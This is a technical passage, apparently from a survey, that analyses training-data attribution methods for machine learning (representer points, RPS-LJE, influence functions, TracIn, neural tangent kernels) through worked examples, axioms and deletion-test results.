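Suppose the model has a single weight θ, both training examples have activation 1, their targets are 3 and 1, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². The average loss is lowest at θ₀ = 2, and the Hessian is 1. At θ₁ = 2.1, the slopes of the two examples' losses are −0.9 and 1.1. For a test input with activation 1, the scores are ½(2.1 + 0.9) = 1.5 and ½(2.1 − 1.1) = 0.5, which add up to 2, the model's output at θ₀.

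### What the new scores contain

Both scores in this example include 1.05, half the output of the nearby model. The remaining parts, 0.45 and −0.55, sum to −0.1. In general, every training example receives the same share θ₁·a_t/n, so this share has no effect on the ranking for that test input. Since θ₁ is close to θ₀, the equal shares add up to almost the whole logit. Sui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the RPS-LJE sum and the prediction, but that is weak evidence about the part that ranks the examples. The shared part can also reverse the sign of a score. The second training example pulls the weight down towards 1, but its total score is positive, so it would count as excitatory.

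The remaining expression, −s_i (a_i·H⁻¹a_t)/n, is an influence function for the logit, restricted to the last layer and computed at θ₁ instead of θ₀. Sui and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, and *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) also calls the method very similar to an influence function for the last layer.

On the ResNet, RPS-LJE and influence-function scores for the top training images had a correlation above 0.999 for almost every test image. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the median correlation was about −0.06. Sui and colleagues attribute such differences to the added share and to a factor in influence functions that depends on the test input. But in a model with one logit, both are constant across training examples. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, and multiplying by a constant can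 only reverse its sign. The disagreement must therefore come from something else, such as the different weights or the details of the computation.

Using the inverse Hessian can make the rankings more specific to each test image. With squared error, the two training images with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) give a diagonal Hessian with entries 100 and 1. Its inverse divides the first activation, which the images share, by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The similarity a_i·H⁻¹a_t is then 2 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched pair, instead of 101 and 99. With the same factors of 1.5 and 1, the top training image for each test image is now its match.

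Sui and colleagues, however, write the result differently in their equation 11. They want each score to be a coefficient α_i times the ordinary inner product a_i·a_t, as in the original method, so they divide θ₁ by the vector a_i. According to their appendix, they take the reciprocal entry by entry, but this doesn't preserve the logit. With θ₁ = (0.5, −0.5), a_i = (1, 2) and a_t = (0.8, 0.6), the correct logit θ₁·a_t is 0.1. The reciprocal of a_i is (1, 0.5). Its inner product with θ₁ is 0.25, and multiplying by a_i·a_t = 2 gives 0.5. The division is also undefined when an activation is zero, which is common after a ReLU.

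The equation also moves H⁻¹ out of the similarity and into α_i, which is valid only in special cases, such as when H is a multiple of the identity matrix. The sum over training examples is still correct if computed in the form derived above, but its terms don't separate into a fixed global importance and the inner product a_i·a_t, which is how *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes RPS-LJE.

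RPS-LJE drops the extra training, but its derivation still begins by assuming a stationary point. Sui and colleagues note that this assumption may fail when training stops early. The survey also mistakenly credits the method with dropping the assumption.

A parameter much like λ can also return. With softmax, adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the probabilities, so the unpenalised Hessian has no inverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number to each diagonal entry. An L2 penalty of λ‖θ‖² changes the Hessian in the same way, by adding 2λ. According to the survey, damping is difficult to tune because there may be no correct answer to compare with. Sui and colleagues found that the rankings were stable when they varied the size of the gradient step, but they report no such test for damping.

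### Testing the repair

RPS-LJE returned a different list for each of the four cars that had shared one list, with 11 different images across the 12 places. For one of the cars, the top three images stayed the same as the gradient step varied from 0.0005 to 0.01.

Sui and colleagues also ran the label-repair test on IMDB reviews, using a Bi-LSTM, which reads text in both directions, and on loan applicants in the German Credit dataset, using XGBoost. The flipped labels lowered test accuracy from 100% to 89% for cars and horses, from 89.8% to 70.9% for the reviews, and from 78.5% to 73.4% for the loan applicants.

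After 40% of the images had been checked, RPS-LJE had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original method, an improvement of 3%. This is a small gain, since 20 to 30% of the roughly 10,000 training labels were flipped, or at least 2,000. On IMDB the gain was about 35 labels, or 1%. On German Credit, RPS-LJE did slightly better than influence functions. Sui and colleagues left out the original method there because its refit doesn't work with tree ensembles.

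They also argue that the new explanations are more coherent. For a positive review that begins "This movie", all three top training reviews begin with "This". For loan applicants, they report that the top training examples always have the same checking-account status as the test case, but for two of the three further applicants in their appendix, most of the top examples have a different status. A shared opening word or account status also doesn't show that a training example affected the prediction.

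### What label repair can show about one prediction

The label-repair test scores each training example only for its contribution to its own prediction. Each example is its own test input, so the share θ₁·a_t/n also varies between examples here and can affect their order. The extra 60 labels are therefore not evidence that RPS-LJE ranks training examples better for a single prediction.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *DualXDA*, shows that a method can be good at finding wrong labels but bad at picking training examples from the predicted class, or the reverse. On MNIST, influence functions scored 0.991 at finding wrong labels, where a random order would score 0.5. But the training image they ranked highest belonged to the predicted class in only 10.7% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. A method that compares the gradients of logits scored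 only 0.030 at finding wrong labels, but its highest-ranked image belonged to the predicted class in 97.9% of cases. On CIFAR-10, however, influence functions did well on both tests.

Another of their tests is better at detecting class-wide lists. They merged the original classes at random into larger ones, trained a network on the merged labels, and checked whether the training image each method ranked highest came from the same original class as the test image. A method that returns one image for a whole merged class can be right for only one of the original classes inside it. Representer points passed in 30% of cases on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.5% and 84% for gradient comparison. The gradient comparison on CIFAR-10 used an approximation.

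They also put a mark on some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the mark with that class. Representer points then did best of all the methods. On MNIST, for every marked test image that the network assigned to that class, their top training image was also marked. This is useful for finding a flaw in the data, but a method that gave the same list for every test image in the class would score just as well if a marked image were at the top.

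*TRAK* (2023), which introduces another attribution method, accepts detecting wrong labels as a useful proxy but warns that the results may depend too much on the task. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports detecting wrong labels as an application, separately from tests that compare scores with the predictions of retrained models. Yeh, Taly and colleagues prefer deletion tests, in which they remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure how the prediction changes.

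## Representer points, influence functions and TracIn as one family

A representer value is the product of a training example's coefficient and that example's similarity to the test input. Influence functions have the same form, and TracIn adds up several such products. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, call all scores of this form generalized representers. They argue that only such scores satisfy a natural set of axioms.

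### Six axioms

Let φ(x_i → x) be the score of training example i in an explanation of the model's output f(x), where the output is a single number such as a logit. The axioms are:

- Additivity: the scores sum to the output, Σ φ(x_i → x) = f(x).
- Self-explanation: a training example that has no effect on its own output has no effect on any other. If φ(x_i → x_i) = 0, then φ(x_i → x) = 0 for every x.
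- Symmetric zero: if two training examples have nonzero scores for themselves, and one has a score of zero for the other, the reverse score is zero too. So φ(x_i → x_j) = 0 implies φ(x_j → x_i) = 0.
- Symmetric cycle: around any loop of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions. For three examples, φ(x_1 → x_2) φ(x_2 → x_3) φ(x_3 → x_1) = φ(x_1 → x_3) φ(x_3 → x_2) φ(x_2 → x_1).
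- Continuity: a tiny change in the test input changes the scores only slightly. As x' approaches x, φ(x_i → x') approaches φ(x_i → x).
- Irreducibility: for any set of training examples, the square table of their scores for one another has a determinant of at least zero. For two examples, φ(x_1 → x_1) φ(x_2 → x_2) ≥ φ(x_1 → x_2) φ(x_2 → x_1), so their scores for each other can't outweigh their scores for themselves.

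According to Theorem 7 of the paper, the last five axioms hold for every training set exactly when

φ(x_i → x) = α_i K(x_i, x)

for some numbers α_i and some continuous kernel K. Additivity is a separate demand. A given kernel can meet it only if the model's output is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points. Otherwise the scores can only sum to an approximation of the output.

### Why the score splits into two factors

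If the scores have this form, the ratio φ(x_i → x_j)/φ(x_j → x_i) equals α_i/α_j, because a kernel is symmetric. For example, if the first training example has a score of 6 for the second, and the second has a score of 3 for the first, then α_1 is twice α_2.

The proof reverses this reasoning. It sets the coefficient of a reference example to 1 and finds every other coefficient from such ratios. If an example and the reference have scores of zero for each other, the proof links them through a chain of other examples and multiplies the ratios along it. The symmetric cycle axiom guarantees that every chain gives the same coefficient. Dividing each score by its example's coefficient then leaves a symmetric function of the two inputs. The first two of the five axioms deal with scores of zero, and the last two are there to make the symmetric function a kernel.

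The theorem therefore depends mostly on the symmetric cycle axiom, which is also the axiom a critic has the best reason to reject. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law, but it isn't clear why someone looking for the source of a mistake should care about products of scores around a loop. For nonzero scores, the axiom is equivalent to saying that each example has a single coefficient, which is most of the theorem's conclusion.

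Irreducibility has a different problem, because ordinary representer points can violate it, contrary to Theorem 7. For a single data point, the determinant is the point's score for itself, so the axiom requires that score not to be negative. But in the earlier two-point example, the second training point has α = −0.5 and a similarity of 1 to itself, so its score for itself is −0.5. Applying the condition to K instead of to the scores would be a natural repair.

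Three of the axioms also compare training examples only with one another. The theorem extends these axioms to new inputs by requiring them to hold for every training set. But adding an input to a neural network's training set would change the features, and therefore the kernel.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the trained weights θ would change if one training example counted slightly more. They add ε times the example's loss to the average loss. If g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, the new minimum θ_ε satisfies

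(1/n) Σ g_k(θ_ε) + ε g_i(θ_ε) = 0.

As ε grows from zero, the first term changes at the rate H dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of the average loss, and the second changes at the rate g_i. The two must cancel, so

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_i.

Now let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. By the chain rule, g_i = s_i ∇f(x_i), where s_i is the slope of the loss in the output. The output for a test input x therefore changes at the rate

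−s_i [∇f(x_i)·H⁻¹∇f(x)].

The coefficient α_i is −s_i, and the expression in brackets is the kernel. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is this score times −1/n. Koh and Liang usually explain the loss on a test example instead of the output, which multiplies all the scores for that test example by the same number.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can change which training examples appear helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens and scored the training images for a test image of a seven. When they left out H⁻¹, every image of a seven appeared helpful and every image of a one appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Representer values after a ReLU have predictable signs for the same reason. With H⁻¹ included, many of the harmful images were sevens. Koh and Liang describe the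 Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples, so an example has more influence if it pulls the weights in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the others.

The influence scores don't add up to the output. Without a penalty, the gradients g_i sum to zero at a stationary point, so the scores sum to zero for every test input. Koh and Liang include any penalty in each example's loss, which keeps the sum at zero but adds a penalty term to each g_i, so the score is no longer exactly α_i K(x_i, x).

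The bracketed expression is also a kernel only if the Hessian H has no negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Koh and Liang's derivation guarantees this by assuming a strictly convex loss, but they note that a deep network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Adding enough damping to H removes them. With n training examples and p weights, forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once per test input, then taking its dot product with each training gradient.

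### TracIn and the neural tangent kernel

TracIn measures how training on an example changes the loss on a test example. When gradient descent uses training example i, it moves the weights by −η g_i, where η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. This lowers the test loss by about η g_i·g_test, where g_test is the gradient of the test loss. TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used example i.

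Garima and colleagues also define an ideal version of TracIn, which uses the actual fall in the test loss at each step. Its scores sum exactly to the total fall in the test loss over training, so it is additive for the loss but not for the logit. On a small MNIST network, the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. But the ideal version assumes that each step uses one training example and that the optimiser has no momentum, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic.

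It would also be impractical to replay every step for each new test input. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved sets of weights, or checkpoints, θ_k:

TracInCP = Σ_k η_k g_i(θ_k)·g_test(θ_k).

Tsai and colleagues replace the test loss with the output, which gives

−Σ_k η_k s_i(θ_k) [∇f(x_i)·∇f(x)],

where each bracket uses the weights at checkpoint k. The bracket is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced to describe how a network's outputs change during training. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

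The last-layer part of ∇f(x) is a(x), so the neural tangent kernel equals a(x)·a(x') plus terms from the lower layers. Take a network with two weights, f(x) = vwx, where w is in the first layer and v is in the second. The derivative of f is wx with respect to v and vx with respect to w, so the kernel is (w² + v²)xx'. Representer points use only the last-layer term, w²xx'. The kernel depends on both weights, so it can change during training.

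Jacot and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further assumptions of this theory, including an infinitesimal learning rate and weights that stay close to their starting values. If the kernel stayed constant, TracInCP would reduce to one kernel with coefficient α_i = −Σ_k η_k s_i(θ_k).

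In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, and TracInCP can then violate the symmetric cycle axiom. Suppose we have three training examples and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, every pair has a similarity of 1 and every coefficient is 1. By the second, the network has learned to separate the third example from the other two, so its similarity to them is 0, while the first two still have a similarity of 1 to each other. The network now fits the second example exactly, so that example's coefficient is 0, but the first example's coefficient is still 1. The total score of the first example for the second is 2, and every other score between different examples is 1. The product of the scores around the cycle is therefore 2 in one direction and 1 in the other.

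Tsai and colleagues therefore describe TracIn as an extension of their framework to several kernels. It seems better to relax the axiom than to reject TracIn, because knowing when in training an example mattered is useful. When Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the ranking from the 30th checkpoint had more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the ranking from the 150th had more mislabelled trucks.

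Other work also finds that a training example has no single coefficient that holds for every test input. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) adds up the neural tangent kernel over training. With infinitely small steps, the final output equals the initial output plus a sum over training examples, but each coefficient is an average of loss slopes weighted by the tangent kernel, so it depends on the test input. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact sum for steps of ordinary size, with one kernel machine for each training step. These sums cover every layer and need neither a penalty nor a stationary point, but they don't give each training example a fixed global importance or explain the initial output.

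*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using few checkpoints adds its own error. Late checkpoints contribute little because the gradients are small by then. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did.

The neural tangent kernel can also violate the continuity axiom. The slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1, so in a network with ReLUs the gradient ∇f(x) can jump when x changes slightly.

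A rough kernel approximation can still be useful. The attribution method TRAK begins by approximating the network with a kernel machine. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that TRAK's approximations can introduce large errors but still separate highly influential training examples from weakly influential ones.

### Three ways to find the coefficients

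Once we have chosen a kernel, we still need the numbers α_i. Tsai and colleagues give three methods.

The first, the surrogate derivative, fits a penalised sum of kernels to the network's outputs and computes each α_i from the slope of the loss at the fitted values. With the last-layer kernel, this is the refit in Yeh and colleagues' 2018 paper. The scores sum to the output of the fitted surrogate.

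The target derivative does not require the fit. It uses the negative slope of the original training loss as the coefficient, α_i = −∂L_i/∂f(x_i), as influence functions do. This coefficient is easy to compute, but the scores need not sum to any particular value.

The third method, tracking, fits the sum of kernels by gradient descent, without a penalty, and keeps a running total for each training example. Each time a step uses example i, the method adds

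−(η/b) × (slope of the loss on example i)

to α_i, where b is the number of examples in the batch. With a fixed kernel, the totals give the fitted function exactly, apart from its starting value, even if training stops early. To save time, Tsai and colleagues track the slopes during the network's own training instead and combine them with a kernel from a single set of weights. The sum is then no longer exact, but this version did best of the three in their deletion tests.

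Tsai and colleagues justify using the target derivative to approximate the surrogate derivative on the grounds that the surrogate should match the network and a well-trained network should match the labels. But when these matches hold, both derivatives approach zero, and the ratios between small derivatives can be very different.

### Two identical training points

The three methods can disagree even in a very small case. Take two identical training points with activation a = 1 and target y = 1, the loss ½(θa − y)², and λ = 0.25. Training minimises

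½(θ − 1)² + 0.25θ².

The slope is (θ − 1) + 0.5θ, which is zero at θ = 2/3. There, each point's loss has a slope of 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The factor −1/(2λn) is −1, so α = (1/3, 1/3). For a test input with activation 1, each representer value is 1/3, and the two sum to the output, 2/3.

But α = (2/3, 0) gives the same function, and so does (5/3, −1), which would make one copy excitatory and the other inhibitory. In general, we can add any c to one coefficient and subtract it from the other without changing the function. Tsai and colleagues prove for any kernel that if a set of coefficients gives zero at every training point, it gives zero everywhere, so adding it to α changes no prediction.

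The six axioms allow both (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 0) as scores for two identical examples, because none of them requires identical examples to receive identical scores. Shapley values, another way of dividing a total, do meet this requirement.

If the original network had no penalty and outputs exactly 1 for both points, refitting it to its own outputs with λ = 0.25 gives (1/3, 1/3) again. The target derivative gives (0, 0), because the network has no error left. The result from tracking depends on the order of the steps. If training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1 and uses one point at a time, the first step moves θ to 1, so the point used first gets all the credit and its copy gets none. If both points are in the same batch, they get 1/2 each. Garima and colleagues see TracInCP's disregard for the order of the examples as an advantage, since another training run would use a different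 order.

The total credit of a group of copies is therefore much more meaningful than any one copy's share. The same holds for near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, because moving an amount c of the coefficient from example 1 to example 2 changes the output by c(a_2 − a_1)·a_t. This change is tiny when the two examples' activations almost match.

Equal shares can also mislead a reader who looks only at the top of the list. With 100 copies instead of two, the output is still 2/3, but each copy's value is only 0.0067. An unrelated example with a value of 0.02 would rank above every copy. Grouping near-duplicates and adding their values before ranking would help.

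Conflicting labels cause the opposite problem. If the two identical points have targets of 1 and −1, the solution is θ = 0 and the loss slopes give α = (1, −1). Both points get large scores, but the scores cancel for every test input, and α = (0, 0) would describe the same model. Such scores are useful for finding a labelling conflict but not for explaining the output.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy in the training text makes attribution for language models less accurate. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores whole subsets by how much removing them would increase the model's uncertainty about a test input. The scores agree with influence functions for single examples, but more varied subsets score higher, so a second copy of an example should add little to a subset's score.

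### Penalties other than L2

Representer points rely on the L2 penalty, whose gradient is proportional to the weights. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to penalties that push the weights towards a simpler structure. Such penalties are common when a model has more weights than training examples.

One is the L1 penalty, λ Σ|θ_j|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Where a weight is not zero, the slope of |θ_j| is its sign, +1 or −1. For a linear model θ·x, a zero total gradient then means

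−(1/(λn)) Σ s_i x_ij = sign(θ_j),

where x_ij is feature j of training example i. Multiplying both sides by |θ_j| gives back the weight θ_j. It also gives zero where the weight is zero. The output for a test input x' is therefore

θ·x' = Σ α_i K(x_i, x'), where α_i = −s_i/(λn) and K(x_i, x') = Σ_j |θ_j| x_ij x'_j.

The plain inner product becomes one that weights each feature by |θ_j|, so features that the model ignores drop out of the similarity.

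If the second target in the two-point example changes from −1 to −0.2 and an L1 penalty replaces the L2 penalty, with λ still 0.25, the solution is θ = (0.5, 0). The second weight is zero because the slope of the second point's loss, 0.2, is too small to overcome the penalty. That slope gives the second point a coefficient of −0.4, but its kernel value is zero for every test input. For the test input (0.8, 0.6), the first point therefore contributes the whole output, 0.4. With the L2 penalty, the second weight would be −0.1, and the second point would contribute −0.06.

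The L1 sum is exact, but it explains less than the L2 sum. The training examples' contributions to a nonzero weight θ_j always add up to +1 or −1 before they are multiplied by |θ_j|. So they account for the weight's sign, but its size comes from the trained model.

For other penalties in this class, the kernel compares the inputs after projecting them onto the smaller space that contains the solution. One such penalty is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a weight matrix's singular values. These values are the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the matrix, so the penalty favours matrices with few patterns. Recommender systems use it to predict a table of ratings with one row per user and one column per film.

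Here even the kernel is not unique. A predicted rating can be explained as a sum over other users' ratings of the same film or as a sum over the same user's ratings of other films, and either sum equals the full prediction. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues merge the scores from both sums to rank training examples, so the merged scores add up to twice the prediction.

In one of their examples, a model predicted that a user would give "Star Trek VI" 3.89 out of 5. The user's 5 for "Star Trek IV" had a score of 3.12, and their 2 for "Star Trek V" had a score of −2.86. The model was not given titles or genres, so it must have learned from the ratings that these films are related. It was an ordinary matrix factorisation model trained without the nuclear norm. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues assume that its limited number of patterns acts like the penalty, and they drop the factor 1/(λn) because there is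 no λ. The scores can still rank the user's past ratings, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they add up to the prediction.

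## Does a high score show what removing an example would change?

A training example's share of a logit can be far larger than the effect of deleting it, as we saw with duplicates. We can calculate that effect in more than one way, even for a model with a single weight.

### Four numbers for one duplicate

In the previous section's example, two identical training points have activation 1 and target 1, and λ = 0.25. The trained weight is 2/3, and each training point contributes 1/3 to the output of 2/3 for a test input with activation 1.

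Suppose we delete one copy and let the other keep its weight of ½ in the average. Training now minimises

½ · ½(θ − 1)² + 0.25θ².

The slope, ½(θ − 1) + ½θ, is zero at θ = 1/2. The output falls by 1/6, half the deleted copy's share.

An influence function estimates this fall from the slope at the current weights. The Hessian of the penalised loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the gradient of the deleted copy's loss is −1/3. The output therefore changes at a rate of (1/3)/1.5 = 2/9 per unit of weight, so the predicted fall from removing a weight of ½ is 1/9. This estimate is too low because the slope gets steeper as the copy loses weight. If one copy counts w times as much as usual, the output is (1 + w)/(2 + w), whose slope is 1/9 at w = 1 and 1/4 at w = 0.

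But most training code averages the loss over however many examples there are. After the deletion, the remaining copy makes up the whole average, so the objective and the output stay the same.

So the copy's score could be 1/3, 1/6, 1/9 or 0. The gap between the first number and the others remains in a larger dataset. With 100 copies, each contributes 0.00667 to the output. Deleting one at fixed weights lowers the output by 0.00224, and the influence function predicts 0.00222. The influence function is now accurate, but each copy's contribution is still about three times the effect of deleting it.

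The share is sometimes the better guide to deletion, though. In the earlier example with training activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), deleting the first point at fixed weights lowers the output for the test input (0.8, 0.6) from 0.1 to −0.3. This drop of 0.4 equals the point's representer value, while the influence function predicts only 0.2. The two activations are orthogonal, so the second point can't make up for the loss of the first. Representer values overstate the effect of deletion when other examples can make up for the loss, as is usual in a large dataset.

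We therefore have to specify what we mean by removing an example before we judge a method. The result can depend on whether we delete one example or many, whether the other examples keep their weights, and whether retraining starts from the same initial network weights. It can also depend on whether we retrain the lower layers, because representer values are computed with those layers fixed.

### Testing a ranking by retraining

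Yeh, Taly and colleagues prefer deletion tests, which remove the k training examples that a method ranks as most favourable or most unfavourable and then retrain the model. Removing the favourable examples should lower the retrained model's prediction for the correct class, and removing the unfavourable ones should raise it. They remove groups because correcting a mistake often requires changing more than one example. They average the change over several values of k, and over several retrainings because two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

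This test covers only the two ends of a ranking. The linear datamodelling score covers all of it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it for each test input as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the test input.
3. Predict each of these outputs from the attribution scores. With additive scores, this means adding up the scores of the examples that remain.
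4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its order has no relation to the right one. Only the order counts, so a method whose attribution scores were all three times too large could still get a 1.

The two tests also handle duplicates differently. If an example has 100 copies, a random 1% cut removes about one of them, and the remaining copies make up for the missing one in every subset. A deletion test may remove 50 copies at once if they fill the top of the list, and the prediction may still hardly change.

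### How representer points did

In 2023, Tsai and colleagues ran deletion tests on representer points and related methods, using small three-layer convolutional networks. They reduced four datasets to two classes each, with about 6,000 training examples per class. Two of the datasets contain images, and the other two are Toxicity (online comments) and AGnews (news articles). For each test input, they removed up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that a method ranked as most unfavourable. They then measured the average rise in the model's score, where a larger rise is a better result for the method.

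| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer similarity, tracked coefficients | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Tangent kernel, tracked coefficients | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

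Representer points beat random removal, but TracIn beat them on every dataset. On text, the best method combined the neural tangent kernel with coefficients tracked during training, and it scored about three to six times as high as representer points. The influence functions tested on text used only the last layer, so their similar results are weak evidence of how influence functions for a whole network would perform.

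The method in the third row uses the same last-layer similarity as representer points but takes its coefficients from the course of training instead of from the refit. On AGnews, this change alone raises the result from 0.86 to 2.14, three quarters of the way to the best method. On Toxicity, it covers more than half of the distance. On CIFAR-10, the choice of kernel mattered more. A poor result for representer points can therefore come from the coefficients rather than from the use of the last layer.

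Part of each gain may also come from a change in class balance. After a ReLU, all the unfavourable examples for a representer explanation belong to the other class. Removing 10% of the data then takes away a fifth of that class, which could raise the score whichever of its examples we remove. Random removal from the other class would be a better baseline than random removal from both classes, which doesn't control for this change.

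Yeh, Taly and colleagues had already tested representer points on larger language models. They fine-tuned a small version of BERT on 50,000 comments, chose 40 test comments, and removed between 10 and 100 training comments for each. They retrained the model ten times for each group. Removing the comments that representer points ranked as most favourable lowered the prediction by 0.008 on average, and removing the most unfavourable ones raised it by 0.021. With the researchers' own method, which uses gradients in the first layer, the changes were 0.100 and 0.149. On AGnews, the changes were 0.016 and 0.028 with representer points, and 0.166 and 0.130 with the researchers' method.

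A much simpler baseline also did better than representer points on both datasets. It multiplied the word overlap between two texts by the product of their loss gradients at the output, and gave changes of 0.067 and 0.063 on the comments. The networks in these experiments are far smaller than current language models, but unlike most of the later work, the experiments test representer points themselves.

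### First layer, last layer or middle

Yeh, Taly and colleagues argue that these results are weak because gradients in the last layer cancel out. If one training example pulls a weight up by 5 and another pulls it down by 4, the weight moves by only 1, but both examples get large scores through it. Their cancellation ratio divides the total length of the individual pulls by the distance the weights moved, which gives 9 here. They expect a high ratio to make scores less informative, because most examples then look important.

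Biases are the clearest case, since nearly every example affects them. In a small convolutional network for AGnews, the cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the other weights. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved its rankings. The fall after removing favourable examples grew from 0.036 to 0.065, and the rise after removing unfavourable ones from 0.011 to 0.046.

Results from the same network support their case about layers. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so examples are harder to tell apart near the output. The cancellation ratio was 1,863 in the first layer and 2,966 in the last. Removing the examples TracIn scored as favourable lowered the prediction by 0.077 when it used only the first layer, and by 0.016 when it used only the last. With only the last layer, removing the examples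 it scored as unfavourable also lowered the prediction.

Influence scores can be computed from a language model's first layer, which holds one vector for each word. Two texts can only get a score there through words they share, though the special tokens that mark the start and end of every text provide some overlap even when no ordinary words match. The gradient for a word also reflects the word's context, because it passes through all the layers above. In one comparison, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentence pairs that used it to negate a verb and had the same label. The similarity was −0.05 when the second pair used the word in "not only".

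Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the explanation and the choice of layer. They fine-tuned four language models (RoBERTa-Large with 355 million parameters, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B) on eight text classification tasks. Each task had up to 4,500 training examples, with 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong. They scored the training examples by their influence on a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy on new examples. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

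Cancellation was indeed lowest in the word vectors, but it hardly predicted which layers were useful. For the three models they report, its rank correlation with accuracy after retraining was between −0.3 and 0.3, and mostly within 0.1 of zero. They also prove that including weights with high cancellation can better separate wrong labels from correct ones. For example, suppose a mislabelled example pulls a weight up by 1 and a correctly labelled one pulls it down by 1. The weight doesn't move, so the cancellation ratio is infinite. Yet a validation example that pulls the weight down gives the two training examples opposite scores, which separates the wrong label from the correct one.

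Attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually gave the best rankings. Middle layers did well on Mistral and Qwen, but not on all four models. Vitel and Chhabra compared set-ups by win rate, which is how often one beat another on the same task with the same seed. On Mistral, the best set-up was DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, applied to layers 8 to 15 of 32 (counting from zero), with a win rate of 0.71. On Qwen, early and middle layers also did best. On RoBERTa-Large, the best results came from the last quarter of the attention layers, with a win rate of 0.70. On Llama, no method beat removing examples at random, which matched the best method's win rate of 0.64.

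The final classification layer did badly in this study too when the researchers averaged scores over the validation examples. They then tried voting, where each validation example gives the most votes to the training example with the lowest score, fewer to the next, and so on. This stops a few very large scores from deciding the result. With voting, TracIn on the final layer rose from 12th to 1st place on Mistral and from 10th to 2nd on RoBERTa-Large. The final layer evidently contained useful information that was lost in averaging.

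The two studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Yeh, Taly and colleagues looked at one prediction at a time. They removed at most 100 examples in most tests, and up to 5,000 on their largest dataset, which has several hundred thousand. Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% of the data to improve accuracy on a whole task. They also kept the word vectors fixed during fine-tuning, so the first layer learned nothing from the examples it was used to rank. That may have put it at a disadvantage, although the first layer still did best when Yeh, Taly and colleagues fixed the word vectors in one test.

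Neither result settles the question for representer points. Vitel and Chhabra didn't test them, and used gradient methods to compute their final-layer scores. Yeh, Taly and colleagues did test representer points, but measured cancellation only for TracIn. They also limited their claim about the last layer to classifiers trained as a whole, and noted that it may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned. The lower layers then don't depend on the fine-tuning data, so representer points miss no influence through those layers.

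### The question that influence functions answer

The original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One reply is that critics compare them with the wrong experiment. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the version people actually compute measures a well-defined quantity other than the effect of retraining without an example.

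That version replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights, and adds damping. Let θ₀ be the current weights, whether or not training has converged. Now choose new weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D_k(θ, θ₀) + ε L_i(θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training examples. D_k is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the loss's linear approximation around the old output. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The middle term gives training example i more weight if ε is positive and less if ε is negative. The last term penalises changes in the weights, and δ is the damping.

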